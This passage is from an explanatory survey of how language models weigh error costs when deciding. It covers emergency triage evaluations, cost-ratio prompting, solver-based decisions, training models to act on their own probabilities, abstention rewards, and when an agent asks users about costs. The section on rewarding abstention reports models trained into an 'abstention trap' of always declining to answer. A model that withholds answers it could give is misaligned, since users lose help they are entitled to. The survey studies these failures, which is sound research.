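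GPT-5-mini's response to stated costs raises a similar doubt. When the prompt described a missed emergency as five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies the model caught rose by roughly 50 percent, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. A system that already makes the best use of its probabilities can normally catch more emergencies only by referring more people. The instruction therefore seems to have improved the model's decisions as well as changed how it weighed the two errors.

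ChatGPT Health's apparent reluctance also doesn't match the models' defaults. The recovered ratios were moderately to strongly weighted against missed emergencies in all 18 combinations of model and reasoning level, including those with GPT-5-mini, whose decisions agreed with the product's most often. GPT-5-mini may still have missed emergencies because it assigned them too low a probability, or the reluctance may have come from the product itself. Yamin and colleagues could not check, because the version that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested is no longer available and OpenAI has not disclosed its instructions, safeguards or exact configuration.

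Another case in the original evaluation suggests inconsistency. Ramaswamy and colleagues described a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health showed a crisis helpline banner in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms and history, and in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results. Those results are almost useless for judging suicide risk, and missing a crisis would have been equally bad in both versions. The difference is hard to explain by any sensible set of priorities, but it is weak evidence about the triage recommendations because a separate safeguard may control the banner.

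Models can also differ more in how well they judge urgency than in how they weigh errors. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares three newer models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4.7 percent of its responses and too much in 5.3 percent. The figures were 9.3 and 6.7 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 13.3 and 7.3 percent for Grok 4.1. ChatGPT-5.5 therefore had the lowest rate of both errors, although the differences in how often the models recommended too much urgency were small enough to be due to chance. If the models had differed only in how they weighed the two errors, the one that recommended too little urgency least often should have recommended too much most often.

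### Four vignettes and a disputed label

The 52 percent figure is based on only two medical emergencies, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). Each emergency had two vignettes, one with test results and one without, and 16 variants of each vignette produced the 64 emergency responses. ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 28 of the 32 asthma responses but only 5 of the 32 ketoacidosis responses.

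In a supplementary test on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, Ramaswamy and colleagues found no such errors in 128 responses. Pooling these responses with those for the original emergencies would reduce the miss rate from 52 to 17 percent. The other models' catch rates of 94 to 100 percent also come from the original four vignettes, so a model that failed every variant of one vignette would drop to 75 percent.

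Yamin and colleagues partly address this with a broader analysis of 1,248 cases, which adds the textbook cases and counts the borderline ones as emergencies. In this larger set, the models with high reasoning ranked an emergency above a non-emergency 88 to 94 percent of the time. Telling GPT-5-mini to prioritize safety raised the share of emergencies it caught by roughly 30 percent and only slightly increased unnecessary referrals. The pattern therefore doesn't depend entirely on the asthma and ketoacidosis cases, though for many of the added cases counted as emergencies, an appointment within two days was also acceptable.

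Doctors also disagree about the asthma cases. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the physician who audited the study did not think the emergency department was the only defensible answer. If an appointment within 24 to 48 hours were also acceptable for asthma, only the ketoacidosis cases would count as clear emergencies, and ChatGPT Health would have caught 27 of 32, or 84 percent.

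The original label also has good support. The three physicians in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study worked from clinical guidelines and agreed closely with one another. In one version of the asthma case, the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly raised. ChatGPT Health itself identified this as an early sign of inadequate breathing, then recommended a less urgent option.

This dispute affects the estimate of how many emergencies ChatGPT Health missed, but not the recovered cost ratios. Yamin and colleagues calculated the ratios by comparing each model's decisions with its own stated probabilities, so they didn't need to know the correct answers, which is a major advantage when experts disagree.

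### How the answer format changes the apparent priorities

The miss rate also depends on how a model has to answer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave six other models the original 60 vignettes, without the variations in race, sex and circumstances, in four formats. On the four emergency vignettes, the models recommended too little urgency at these rates:

| Wording of the case | Choosing one of four letters | Answering in free text |
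|---|---|---|
| Original | 17% | 35% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style | 21% | 50% |

Free text did worse partly because of how the researchers scored it. In the version of the ketoacidosis case without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones, get medical care that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. Two language models scored only the main recommendation in each response. They often classed this advice as an appointment within 24 to 48 hours, which counted as a missed emergency.

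Across all 60 vignettes, about 60 percent of the free-text answers made more urgent care depend on information the model didn't have. This can be the best decision when the risk is intermediate, for the same reason that a doctor should sometimes order a test before choosing a treatment. A cost ratio estimated from a forced choice between going and staying wouldn't account for this option.

The answer format could explain some of the difference between ChatGPT Health and the models that Yamin and colleagues tested. Ramaswamy and colleagues offered ChatGPT Health a middle option, an appointment within 24 to 48 hours, while Yamin and colleagues asked only whether the patient should go to the emergency department. A model that would choose the middle option if offered it might still answer "yes" to that question.

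In the first version of their paper, Fraile Navarro and colleagues concluded that format, not capability, drives triage failures. In an earlier experiment, GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models had sent an asthma patient to the emergency department in every trial when they answered freely, but in 0 to 24 percent of trials when they had to choose a letter. The researchers narrowed their claim after free text did worse than letters in the new replication. They also note that each format produced a separate response, so their results can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored. They did not test ChatGPT Health.

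The internal activity of smaller models suggests that they can recognize an emergency but lose some of that information when they answer. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) examined two Gemma 3 models and Qwen3-8B on the same 60 vignettes. A simple classifier could distinguish emergencies from other cases almost perfectly using the models' internal activity while they processed the patient's description, whichever answer format followed. It did less well using the activity just before the model chose a letter, where features related to the multiple-choice instructions dominated.

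This supports treating assessment and decision as separate steps, but it doesn't show that the models weigh costs in the second step. They may only be matching a case to one of four labels. Free text raised the smaller Gemma model's accuracy by 17 points but lowered the larger one's by 10.

### Stating the ratio

The triage experiments also show how closely newer models can follow stated costs. Yamin and colleagues told each model how bad a missed emergency was relative to an unnecessary referral, using seven ratios that ranged from a hundredth as bad to 100 times as bad. They then compared each stated ratio with the one implied by the model's decisions.

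With reasoning turned on, the GPT and DeepSeek models followed the stated ratios closely across most of the range. GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. With little or no reasoning, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely responded to them. Their implied ratios stayed within a narrow band that favored referral, even when the prompt described unnecessary referrals as the worse error.

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 changed their decisions in the right direction at every reasoning level, but by too little, especially when the cost ratio was extreme. A clinic that asked for a very cautious Claude model would get one less cautious than it wanted. A weak response may be less worrying at the other extreme, where a user says that missing an emergency is a hundredth as bad as an unnecessary trip. That user may have made a mistake, so a developer might not want a health assistant to accept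 the ratio. But nobody has shown that this is why the Claude models responded weakly, and it wouldn't explain their weak response to ratios that favor safety.

These results are better than those from the four diagnosis tasks, possibly because the triage study included newer models and allowed only two actions, with no option to defer. Its prompt may also have helped, because it told the model to choose the action with the lowest expected cost and mentioned "decision analysis training", whereas the diagnosis prompt listed the costs and told the model to consider them. An instruction such as "err on the side of caution" is much vaguer than either, so its effect might be less predictable.

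Replacing the stated costs with the equivalent probability threshold gave similar results. The models that had ignored the costs still failed when the prompt included the threshold, which suggests that converting costs into a threshold was not their only problem.

### Fitting a threshold to reviewed cases

A hospital whose clinicians have chosen a cost ratio can also fit a threshold to cases they have reviewed, using the method described earlier.

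The best threshold may be far from the one the cost ratio implies if a model's probabilities are poorly calibrated, as Yamin and colleagues found for most models. A ratio of five implies referring patients whose chance of needing emergency care is above 17 percent. Suppose a model exaggerates risks, so that only 17 percent of the patients to whom it gives a 40 percent chance need emergency care. The hospital should then refer patients to whom the model gives more than a 40 percent chance.

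A threshold of 40 percent corresponds to a cost ratio of 1.5. If the hospital wanted to steer this model through the prompt, it would need to state a ratio of 1.5 to get decisions that suit a ratio of five, assuming the model follows the instruction exactly. Yamin and colleagues call this adjusted figure the "best fixed utility ratio". It is useful for steering this particular model, but it greatly understates how seriously the hospital takes missed emergencies.

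The method needs a varied set of emergencies. In the main triage analysis, the fitted thresholds depend on only four emergency vignettes, so a few different cases could change them substantially. Changing a patient's race or insurance 16 times tests whether those details affect the recommendation, but adds little information about where to set a threshold for chest pain or a head injury. For setting thresholds, a hospital would learn more from 64 different emergencies than from 16 versions of each of these four.

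## Can prompting, outside calculation or training make actions follow from beliefs?

All three remedies can bring a language model's actions closer to its beliefs, but they differ in how much of the decision the model makes. With outside calculation, the model supplies probabilities and sometimes costs, and ordinary code picks the action. With prompting and training, the model makes the whole decision, but a prompt only gives it instructions, while training teaches it the procedure. Outside calculation seems the most dependable when the decision has a form that code can handle. Training helps small models most, and a good prompt works nearly as well as training for some larger ones.

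### Letting code pick the action

For the meal order, a model would forecast the turnout, someone would supply the two unit costs, and one line of code would return 138. The code can't drift toward the mean or keep the same buffer when the costs change. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a corrected threshold calculated in this way improved all ten models' scores.

Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024) built an early general version in *DeLLMa*. In one test, GPT-4 used a US Department of Agriculture market report to advise a farmer on which fruit to plant. GPT-4 listed uncertain factors that could affect revenue, gave a few possible values for each, and rated each value from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Code converted these ratings to probabilities. GPT-4 then ranked batches of imagined outcomes, each pairing a fruit with a set of conditions, and a Bradley-Terry model turned the rankings into a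 score for each outcome. Code averaged the scores for each fruit and picked the fruit with the highest average.

DeLLMa picked the most profitable fruit in 73 percent of 120 problems and the best of several shares in 64 percent of another 120. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 33 and 35 percent when asked directly. Prompting GPT-4 to list the unknowns and judge their likelihood before deciding didn't help much. With many options, the prompted model often did worse than random guessing.

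This is weaker evidence than it looks. The 120 fruit problems are every possible set of two or more of the same seven fruits in the same year, so the highest-earning fruit is the right answer in 63 of them. The forecasts also contributed little, since replacing GPT-4's probabilities with equal ones in a smaller run lowered its accuracy only from 60 to 58 percent. Much of the gain may have come from making the model compare many concrete outcomes, whatever their probabilities. GPT-4 also supplied the values, not just the beliefs. Its preferences between outcomes matched the researchers' 70 percent of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 77.5 percent of the time.

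*Ask, Clarify, Optimize* divides the work of stock control in a similar way. One language model questions a shop manager until it has filled in a table of demand, delivery times and costs. A conventional solver then searches for the cheapest ordering policy, and another language model explains the result. The test covered 70 invented businesses, with a small model trained on 1,184 human replies playing the manager. The solver-based system's costs were on average 32.1 percent lower than those of GPT-4o, which talked to the same simulated manager but had to work out a policy by itself.

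GPT-4o could have lost because it misunderstood the manager or because it calculated badly. In a test of which it was, GPT-4o received the exact figures, while the paper's own system still had to extract them from a conversation. The gap was 33.4 percent, and GPT-4o showed no detectable difference in performance with and without the exact figures (p = 0.66). If misunderstanding had been the main problem, the exact figures should have removed much of the gap, so most of the fault must lie in the calculation. In one conversation, about a bike repair shop with room for 80 units, GPT-4o advised reordering whenever stock fell to 89. With the exact figures it respected the limit, but it still worked from average demand and neglected the risk of running out.

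GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and it worked without running code in this test. The paper argues that larger models won't close the gap without a solver. Since then, as described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol has written ordering programs that match or beat the best published methods. The calculation still happens in code, but nobody has to build the solver in advance. In the 70 scenarios, a shortage typically cost four to nine times as much as holding a unit, so the test can't show whether GPT-4o would have responded to a different ratio.

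*Bellman Language Models* (Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) makes a more direct comparison in a simulated coding task where every move takes minutes of work. When a language model estimated the probabilities and a solver chose the moves, a task took 29.9 minutes on average, the same as when the solver had the true probabilities, so the estimates were good enough for the best decisions. When a model chose the moves itself, a task took 32.2 to 33.0 minutes, or 8 to 10 percent longer.

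The same researchers also improved on the earlier stock-ordering results. In the benchmark by Baek and colleagues, a model's forecasts helped most when demand was trending. With demand rising and delivery times fixed, the ordering rule scored 0.791 with Gemini's forecasts and 0.626 with its own. With steady demand, Gemini's forecasts lowered the score slightly, from 0.802 to 0.780. The rule's main weakness was that it couldn't detect lost orders.

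Vatsa and Eiers removed that weakness with code that tracks uncertain deliveries as well as demand. Better beliefs alone raised the rule's overall score from 0.445 to 0.531, and a better decision rule raised it to 0.625. The best published method, which lets Gemini make the final decision, had scored 0.538. Some of this lead may come from tuning, since Vatsa and Eiers refined their forecasts while looking at results on the whole benchmark.

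Putting a plan in a model's prompt can work nearly as well as having code carry it out. Vatsa and Eiers tested this on telephone support, where an agent must find and fix faults on a customer's phone. Qwen3.8-27B solved 31 of 114 tasks alone, 69 with a checklist of what to do, and 103 with the checklist and its reasoning mode turned on. It solved 102 when code carried out the same plan and called the model only for the remaining turns. Using code took about 5 model calls per conversation instead of 20. But this task is a weak test of weighing costs, because a random order of checks did almost as well as the optimized one. The unaided model mostly failed by handing customers to a human too early.

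Outside calculation doesn't always produce the cheapest decisions. Vatsa and Eiers also studied failed software tests, where the system can rerun a test, ignore the failure, undo the code change or call a developer. Their solver's decisions cost $14.16 per failure. Qwen3.8-27B, given the same prices and probabilities, averaged $13.23, as did a simple rule of rerunning once and then calling a developer. With only 169 failures, the difference between the solver and the simple rule could be due to chance.

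How the code used the probabilities made a much larger difference. The cost rose to $32.79 when the code treated the most likely explanation as certain, so moving the decision into code doesn't help if the code ignores the other possibilities.

### Training a model to follow its own beliefs

Some organizations can't use the largest models, because their data must stay on their own machines or each call has to be cheap. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues tested whether training could make small models decide coherently. They used three Gemma 4 and three Qwen3.5 models, the largest with 12 billion parameters.

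They wrote 200 cases from public datasets in 20 domains, including loan defaults, hospital readmissions and machine failures. Each case appeared with five pairs of costs, ranging from a false alarm ten times as bad as a miss to a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm, and with eight descriptions of the choice. In one, the model could pay a premium of 100 to insure against a loss of 600. In others, it could stake 100 on a bet that wins 500, or give up a flat fee of 100 for a payment of 600 if the event happened. In each of these, the model should act if the event's probability is above one in six, but the prompt never stated that threshold.

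The researchers first asked the model for the probability five times without mentioning error costs, and averaged the answers. In a new conversation, they gave it the same evidence with a decision to make, and asked for both a probability and an action. This separates distorted beliefs from actions that don't follow from beliefs. Suppose a model initially estimates a patient's risk at 5 percent, and the threshold for referral is 17 percent. If it raises its estimate to 30 percent after reading that a missed case is costly, and then refers the patient, it has distorted its belief but acted consistently with the new one. If its estimate stays at 5 percent but it refers the patient anyway, its action contradicts its belief.

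The first measure is the average change in the stated probability, and the second is the share of actions that contradict the probability stated in the same reply. A model's answers vary from run to run even when nothing has changed, so the researchers estimated this noise and removed it from the first measure. A raw change of 20 points with 12 points of noise would count as 16 points, because independent errors add as squares (20² − 12² = 16²).

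When untrained models answered directly, they contradicted their own stated beliefs in a quarter to a half of decisions, and the larger models did hardly better than the smaller ones. Mentioning payoffs also shifted their stated probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points beyond what noise would explain.

The training examples paired each model's own average belief with the action that had the lowest expected cost under that belief. They never included what happened, so the models learned to connect beliefs to actions but not to forecast better. One version used only short answers, while the other used the model's own reasoning about the evidence, followed by a worked calculation of the payoffs.

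Training on short answers reduced the number of decisions that contradicted a model's beliefs, and it did so for every model. The improvement carried over to five domains left out of training. For five of the six models, the error rate in those domains was within 3 points of the rate in familiar ones, and for the sixth it was lower. The improvement carried over less well to new descriptions of the payoffs. When training had left out a whole type of description, such as both bets and trading contracts, the models still contradicted their beliefs in 16 to 43 percent of decisions.

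Stated probabilities showed the opposite pattern. Training reduced the distortion to between 2 and 12 points. New payoff descriptions added at most 2 points, but distortion was two to three times as large in new domains as in familiar ones. This suggests that the models had learned two partly separate skills: applying costs, which depends on recognizing how the prompt presents them, and keeping a belief stable, which depends on the subject.

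Prompting was a strong alternative to training for Gemma 12B, Qwen 4B and Qwen 9B. When the prompt asked them to reason about the evidence and compare expected values, only 5 to 8 percent of their decisions contradicted their beliefs. Training on worked calculations reduced this to under 2 percent for familiar descriptions. But on completely new types of payoff, three of the six models did worse after this training than with the reasoning prompt alone. The smaller models still erred in 15 to 50 percent of decisions when asked to reason or shown a worked example, so training could help them much more.

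A developer with a capable model should therefore try prompting first. Stating the cost ratio may not be enough, since Yamin, Tang and colleagues found that models often adjusted by the wrong amount.

### Noticing that a cost is missing

A model that always calculates an action will do so even when a necessary cost is missing. To test for this, Yamin and colleagues replaced one or both error costs in half the cases with an irrelevant detail of similar length, as in the student example at the start. The model had to identify whether the false-alarm cost, the miss cost or both were missing, and choose an action only if neither was.

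Untrained models that answered directly identified the condition in only 11 to 43 percent of cases. Always replying that nothing was missing would have scored 50 percent, so these models must have misjudged some of the complete cases too. The last column of the table counts an answer as correct only if the model identified the condition and, in complete cases, chose the action that fits its stated belief.

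| Method | Identified the condition | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, direct answer | 11–43% | at most 30% |
| Untrained, with reasoning or a worked example | at most 87% | about 70% for the larger models |
| Trained on short answers | 85–99.7% | 78–94% |
| Trained with reasoning | 59–93% | lower than short answers for every model |
| Two trained models | same as short answers | 88–99% for five of six models |

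Models trained both to spot missing costs and to choose an action were good at the first task but less good at the second. Those trained on short answers chose the wrong action in 12 to 27 percent of complete cases. In the two-model system, one model checks for missing costs and either names what is missing or passes the case on. The other, trained only on complete cases with worked calculations, chooses the action, and it chose wrongly in 2 to 18 percent of the cases it received. Every model except the smallest Gemma did better with this arrangement than as a single trained model.

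The test is easier than real use because the models are asked whether a cost is missing and given a list of possible answers. A deployed agent would have to raise the question itself. The test also covered only small models without built-in reasoning, so it doesn't show how often current leading models overlook a missing cost.

### Rewarding abstention

Developers can also use rewards to train a model to decide when to answer. TruthRL, a common scheme, gives 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. *TIAR* (2026) points out that these rewards fix the confidence threshold for answering at 50 percent, however much harm an error does. Changing the reward for abstaining moves the threshold. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) uses versions of TruthRL with rewards of −0.5 and 0.5 for abstaining, which put the threshold at 25 and 75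 percent.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adjusting this reward effectively controls the trade-off between accuracy and false answers. But the developer must choose the reward before training, so a user for whom errors are unusually harmful would need a differently trained model, unless the model has learned to respond to a penalty in the prompt.

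This kind of training can also fail early. A model that is right only 30 percent of the time loses 0.4 points on average by answering, so always abstaining is the correct choice at its current accuracy. But abstaining also stops the model from practicing and improving. Once every sampled response is an abstention, all of them earn the same reward and training has nothing to reinforce. *KARL* (2026) reports this "abstention trap" when training Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions.

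*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives the problem mathematically. Its proposed fix resembles rewarding correct answers and also scoring the model's stated confidence with the Brier score. An outside rule could then use that confidence to decide whether to show the answer.

Terven and colleagues compared training the decision into Qwen3-14B with training a separate selector to check its answers. They set thresholds of 65 and 85 percent, using the scoring rule described at the start, under which always abstaining earns zero. The table shows average results on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions:

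| Method | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the threshold in the prompt | 79% | 43% | −0.141 |
| Four versions of reward training | 28–46% | 22–31% | −0.027 to 0.009 |
| Threshold applied to the original model's recalibrated confidence | 20% | 23% | 0.024 |
| Threshold applied to the selector's confidence | 31% | 15% | 0.042 |

The prompt alone did badly. Reward training made the model much more cautious, but none of the changes the researchers tried produced a consistent gain. Applying a threshold to the original model's confidence scored higher on average. The selector did best because its training made it better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given a right answer and a wrong one, it ranked the right one higher 85 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for the original model. A fixed rule then determined how to act on the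 selector's beliefs.

The trained models also responded weakly to the threshold. When it rose from 65 to 85 percent, the share of questions answered fell by only about 2 percentage points in the two versions trained on each question at several thresholds. The selector's share fell from about 41 to 21 percent.

Part of the reason may be that the training subtracts from each response's reward the average reward of the other sampled responses to the same question. A right answer earns 0.35 and a wrong one loses 0.65 at a threshold of 65 percent, while at 85 percent they earn 0.15 and lose 0.85. The difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers is 1 in both cases, so if every sampled response is an answer, the threshold cancels out. The model can learn how heavily errors are penalized only from questions where it answers in some samples and abstains in others.

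However, the selector scored worse than always abstaining on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. It answered about 10 percent of the questions and got 43 percent of those wrong. Its score was −0.012, better than the −0.031 from using the original model's confidence. The researchers had trained and calibrated the selector only on TriviaQA. Automatic grading also rejected some valid answers, and correcting a sample of them raised the selector's score to −0.004.

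### Answering, retrieving or deferring

An agent often has more useful options than answering or abstaining, such as looking up evidence or passing the question to a stronger model. The expected-cost rule still applies. Suppose a wrong answer costs 10 and a model is 70 percent sure, so answering costs 3 on average. If a search costs 1 and would raise its chance of being right to 90 percent, searching costs 2 on average, including the search. If a stronger model costs 2.5 to use and is right 98 percent of the time, passing the question on costs 2.7. The model should search, because that has the lowest expected cost. If it were 95 percent sure, it should answer immediately, at an expected cost of 0.5.

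These numbers are hard to estimate for each question. In *A Regime Theory of Controller Class Selection for LLM Action Decisions*, Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied how finely a system should tailor its choice of action when it has limited data. They compared taking the same action every time, choosing one action for each group of similar questions, and deciding question by question. Their loss combines wrong answers, the risk of harm and the cost of the action.

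The most flexible method needs enough examples to show that it helps. In the researchers' theory, the number required grows with 1/β², where β is how far the confidence signal's quality exceeds the level needed to break even. Halving that margin quadruples the number of examples needed. For A-OKVQA, a set of questions about images, the estimated requirement was 45 examples, and the researchers had 1,145. Deciding question by question reduced the loss on that set from 0.414 to 0.381.

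FOLIO, a set of logic problems, provided only 203 of the roughly 1,900 examples needed. Deciding question by question slightly raised the loss, from 0.752 to 0.755, while deciding by group lowered it to 0.720. The reported ranges come from repeated runs on the same 203 problems, so a different method might do best on another sample. A company with a few hundred labelled cases should still compare any per-question system with a few coarse rules before relying on it.

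### Coherent decisions from wrong beliefs

An action can follow from a belief and still be wrong if the belief is inaccurate. Suppose the clinician with a 9 percent threshold for referral relies on a model that estimates a 5 percent risk for a patient whose real risk is 20 percent. A coherent model would advise against referral, while an incoherent one that refers almost everyone would do better.

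The objection is correct, and Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their measures assess coherence, not accuracy. Their training could even reinforce a mistaken belief, because the model's own estimates are the targets. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* documents this problem in models deciding whether to accept contracts. They chose roughly rationally given their stated chances of success, but those chances were too high. Making such a model more coherent won't stop it from accepting contracts it is likely to fail.

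Wrong beliefs are easier to correct when actions follow from them. In Vatsa and Eiers's software tests, undoing a good change wasted an hour and calling a developer took 15 minutes, so undoing a change was worthwhile only if it was more than 75 percent likely to be at fault. When the system was confident enough to undo the change, it was right 72 percent of the time. Recalibrating its probabilities lowered the average cost per failure from $16.18 to $14.16 without any change to the assumed costs or the decision method. Correcting the probabilities might have changed nothing if the actions had not depended on them in a known way.

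A harder problem is that a model's stated probability can leave out relevant information. In the diagnosis tests described earlier, the models' choices contained information about patients that their stated probabilities lacked. Code that uses only the stated probability discards this information, and training a model to choose according to that probability may do the same. A developer with records of past outcomes could recover some of it by also prompting the model for a choice, then using the records to estimate the probability from both answers. The code would then apply the user's costs to that estimate.

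## When should an agent ask the user about costs?

An agent should ask about costs when the plausible cost ratios call for different actions and the answer would, on average, reduce error costs by enough to justify taking the user's time and attention. Decision theorists call this average reduction the value of information. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966.

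### What an answer is worth

Suppose an agent is advising one of the two clinicians from the triage example but doesn't know which. The patient has a 20 percent chance of needing emergency care. An unnecessary referral costs 1, and a missed emergency costs either 2 or 10, with equal probability.

As before, referring the patient has an expected cost of 0.8 for either clinician. Keeping the patient at home has an expected cost of 0.4 for one clinician and 2.0 for the other, or 1.2 on average, so an agent that can't ask should refer. An agent that asks will keep the patient at home for the first clinician (0.4) and refer for the second (0.8), for an average of 0.6. Asking therefore lowers the expected cost by 0.2, so the agent should ask if answering is less than a fifth as bad as an unnecessary referral.

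In general, the value of asking is the expected cost of the best single action minus the average cost when the agent can match its action to the answer. It is never negative, because the agent can always ignore the answer. But it is often zero:

| Chance of an emergency | Best action without asking | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Keep at home | 0 |
| 10% | Keep at home | 0.05 |
| 15% | Refer | 0.28 |
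| 20% | Refer | 0.20 |
| 30% | Refer | 0.05 |
| 50% | Refer | 0 |

At a probability of 50 percent, both clinicians would refer the patient, so the agent has no reason to ask about costs. Asking is useful only when the probability is between their thresholds of 9 and 33 percent. An agent that asked whenever it didn't know the costs would waste a lot of its users' time.

An answer about costs can be useful for many later cases, unlike an answer about one patient's symptoms. If ten of the clinician's next 100 patients have a 20 percent risk and the other 90 are clear-cut, a single question saves about 2 in total. The agent should ask again if the clinician's circumstances change.

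When an agent is choosing a quantity, almost any change in the cost ratio changes the best order, but often by too little to matter. Suppose a surplus meal costs 1 and a missing meal costs either 5 or 9, with equal probability. For the original event, learning the true cost of a missing meal is worth only about 0.6, less than the cost of one surplus meal. If the two possible costs are instead 1 and 9, learning the true cost is worth about 7.

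Sometimes an agent needs two answers before either is useful. Suppose the risk of an emergency is 20 percent, an unnecessary referral costs 1 or 2, and a missed emergency costs 7 or 10, with all four combinations equally likely. Learning only one of the costs never changes the decision to refer, but learning both changes it when a referral costs 2 and a miss costs 7, which saves 0.05 on average. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* warns that an agent that evaluates questions one at a time can fail to ask the right ones, because it ignores how later questions could add to their value.

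### The trap in averaging cost ratios

The calculation for the two clinicians assumed that an unnecessary referral is equally bad for both. But the remote clinic has a low ratio because each transfer ties up its only ambulance, which makes an unnecessary referral worse there. A missed emergency is presumably about as bad there as anywhere else.

If a missed emergency costs 1 in both places, the same ratios of 2 and 10 mean that an unnecessary referral costs 1/2 or 1/10. The average cost is now 0.20 for keeping the patient at home and 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for referring. The agent should keep the patient at home, even though the probabilities and the possible ratios haven't changed.

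The recommendation changes because a ratio of costs doesn't determine their size. If the cost of a referral is fixed at 1, wrongly keeping the patient at home loses 1.2 when the ratio is ten, while wrongly referring loses only 0.4 when it is two, so the possibility that the ratio is ten dominates the average. If the cost of a miss is fixed at 1 instead, those losses become 0.12 and 0.2, and the possibility that the ratio is two matters more.

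Dividing both costs by their sum, as pinball loss does, is harmless when the agent knows the costs. When it is averaging over unknown ratios, this is one more choice of unit:

| What the agent holds fixed | Threshold for referral | Action at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| An unnecessary referral costs 1 | 14% | Refer |
| The two costs add up to 1 | 21% | Keep at home |
| A missed emergency costs 1 | 23% | Keep at home |

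The disagreement grows with the spread of the ratios. If the ratio might be 1 or 100, fixing the cost of a referral gives a threshold of about 2 percent, while fixing the cost of a miss gives about 34 percent. Boutilier (2003) examined this problem for uncertain utility functions in general and found that decisions based on such averages are sensitive to how the agent represents each function.

Minimax regret has the same problem. It favors referral when the cost of a referral is fixed, but favors keeping the patient at home when the cost of a miss is fixed.

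To average over the possible cost ratios, the agent needs to know which cost stays the same across them, or to measure both costs against something else, such as money or days of illness. It should hold the cost of a miss fixed if it is unsure how scarce ambulances are, and the cost of a referral fixed if it is unsure how much harm a delay would do to this patient. If it asks the user for the ratio, it no longer has to average. With the cost of a miss fixed, the user's answer is worth 0.06 of a missed emergency, which is surely more than the trouble of answering a short question.

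### From email assistants to language models

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied expected utility to the choice between acting, asking and doing nothing. Its example was LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft Outlook. LookOut estimated the probability that a user reading a message wanted to schedule something. It could then stay silent, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

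Asking is usually less annoying than an unwanted action but slower than a wanted one, so it is best when the probability that the user wants the action is intermediate. Suppose an unwanted appointment costs 4, failing to offer a wanted one costs 2, and a question costs 0.5. LookOut should then stay silent below 25 percent, ask between 25 and 87.5 percent, and act above that. Horvitz noted that the threshold for acting should rise when the user is concentrating on something else and fall when failing to help would be worse, such as when the user is in a hurry.

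LookOut asked users what they wanted to do. Its costs were default values that users could change, and users could also set the two thresholds directly. *Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) describes a system that asks about the user's preferences until the expected loss from its current recommendation falls below a set level. For the patient with a 20 percent risk, that expected loss is the 0.2 calculated at the start.

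Language models can extend the same approach to open-ended requests. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a model list what the user might want, assign probabilities, and simulate the possible answers to several questions. The model asked the best question only if its expected gain exceeded a set cost per question. Across four kinds of task and a range of question costs, this method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 settings.

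One of the tasks mixed guessing an animal, worth 1 point, with diagnosing a disease, worth 10. When each question carried a small penalty, the method scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best rule that kept asking until the model was confident enough. A single confidence threshold applies equally to both guesses, even though a wrong diagnosis loses ten times as much as a wrong animal. Dong and colleagues gave the method these values, so their result doesn't show that a model can work out the stakes for itself.

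Acting first can be better than asking if the user can easily correct a mistake. Suppose an agent has an even chance of choosing the right action, and correcting it takes the user as much effort as answering a question. Acting first then requires that effort only half the time. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes possible corrections in its calculation of whether to ask. When simulated users could correct a wrong answer, the paper's method needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while every alternative tested needed more.

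On cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, their method satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the preferences when it had examples of other users to draw on. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked roughly five times as many questions. Giving a model more time to think didn't help. Without an explicit method for valuing clarifications, GPT-5.4-mini asked for very few at any reasoning setting above low.

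These results come from simulated users, who always answer and never resent the interruption. Real users also care about timing. Horvitz found that people wanted more time to read long messages before an assistant offered help, so the LookOut assistant waited longer when a message was long. An agent ordering meals should ask about shortages before it contacts suppliers, because a later answer may come too late to change anything.

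### Users with unusual costs

An agent that asks only when the average saving is large enough may never ask the questions that matter to a minority. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) studies this with a model of two groups of users with mostly opposite preferences. A tool can ask about some preferences and must guess the rest. Each correct guess adds 1 to the tool's score, and each question subtracts 1.

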